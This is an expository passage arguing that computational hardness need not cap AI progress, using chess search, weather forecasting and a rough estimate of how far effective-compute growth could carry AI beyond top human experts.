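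This argument has weaknesses. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computing than the worst case requires. Many other problems are only assumed to be hard. In 2026, AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how many steps certain logic problems need.

Brute force is also a poor guide to the way capable systems improve. With 30 legal moves in each position, a chess program that examined every line would need about a million times as much computing to look four moves further ahead. Real programs got better mainly by learning which lines to ignore. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI in general, and cite several mathematical results from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, as examples of what AI systems can already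 do.

Whether returns shrink also depends on the scale used to measure them, as with the Elo ratings of chess programs. Ten more days of accurate weather forecasts is a small return on a millionfold increase in computing when measured in days, but it would be worth a great deal to farmers and shipping companies.

Suppose that each millionfold increase in effective compute brings the same gain in capability, which means strongly diminishing returns. In the example that uses Greenblatt's conversion, AI systems start at the level of a top human expert, and the first such increase puts them ahead of that expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. The 24 orders of magnitude in the Forethought estimate contain four such increases, which would put the final systems ahead of the top expert by about 12 times that gap. The gain per increase and the 24 orders of magnitude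 are both guesses.
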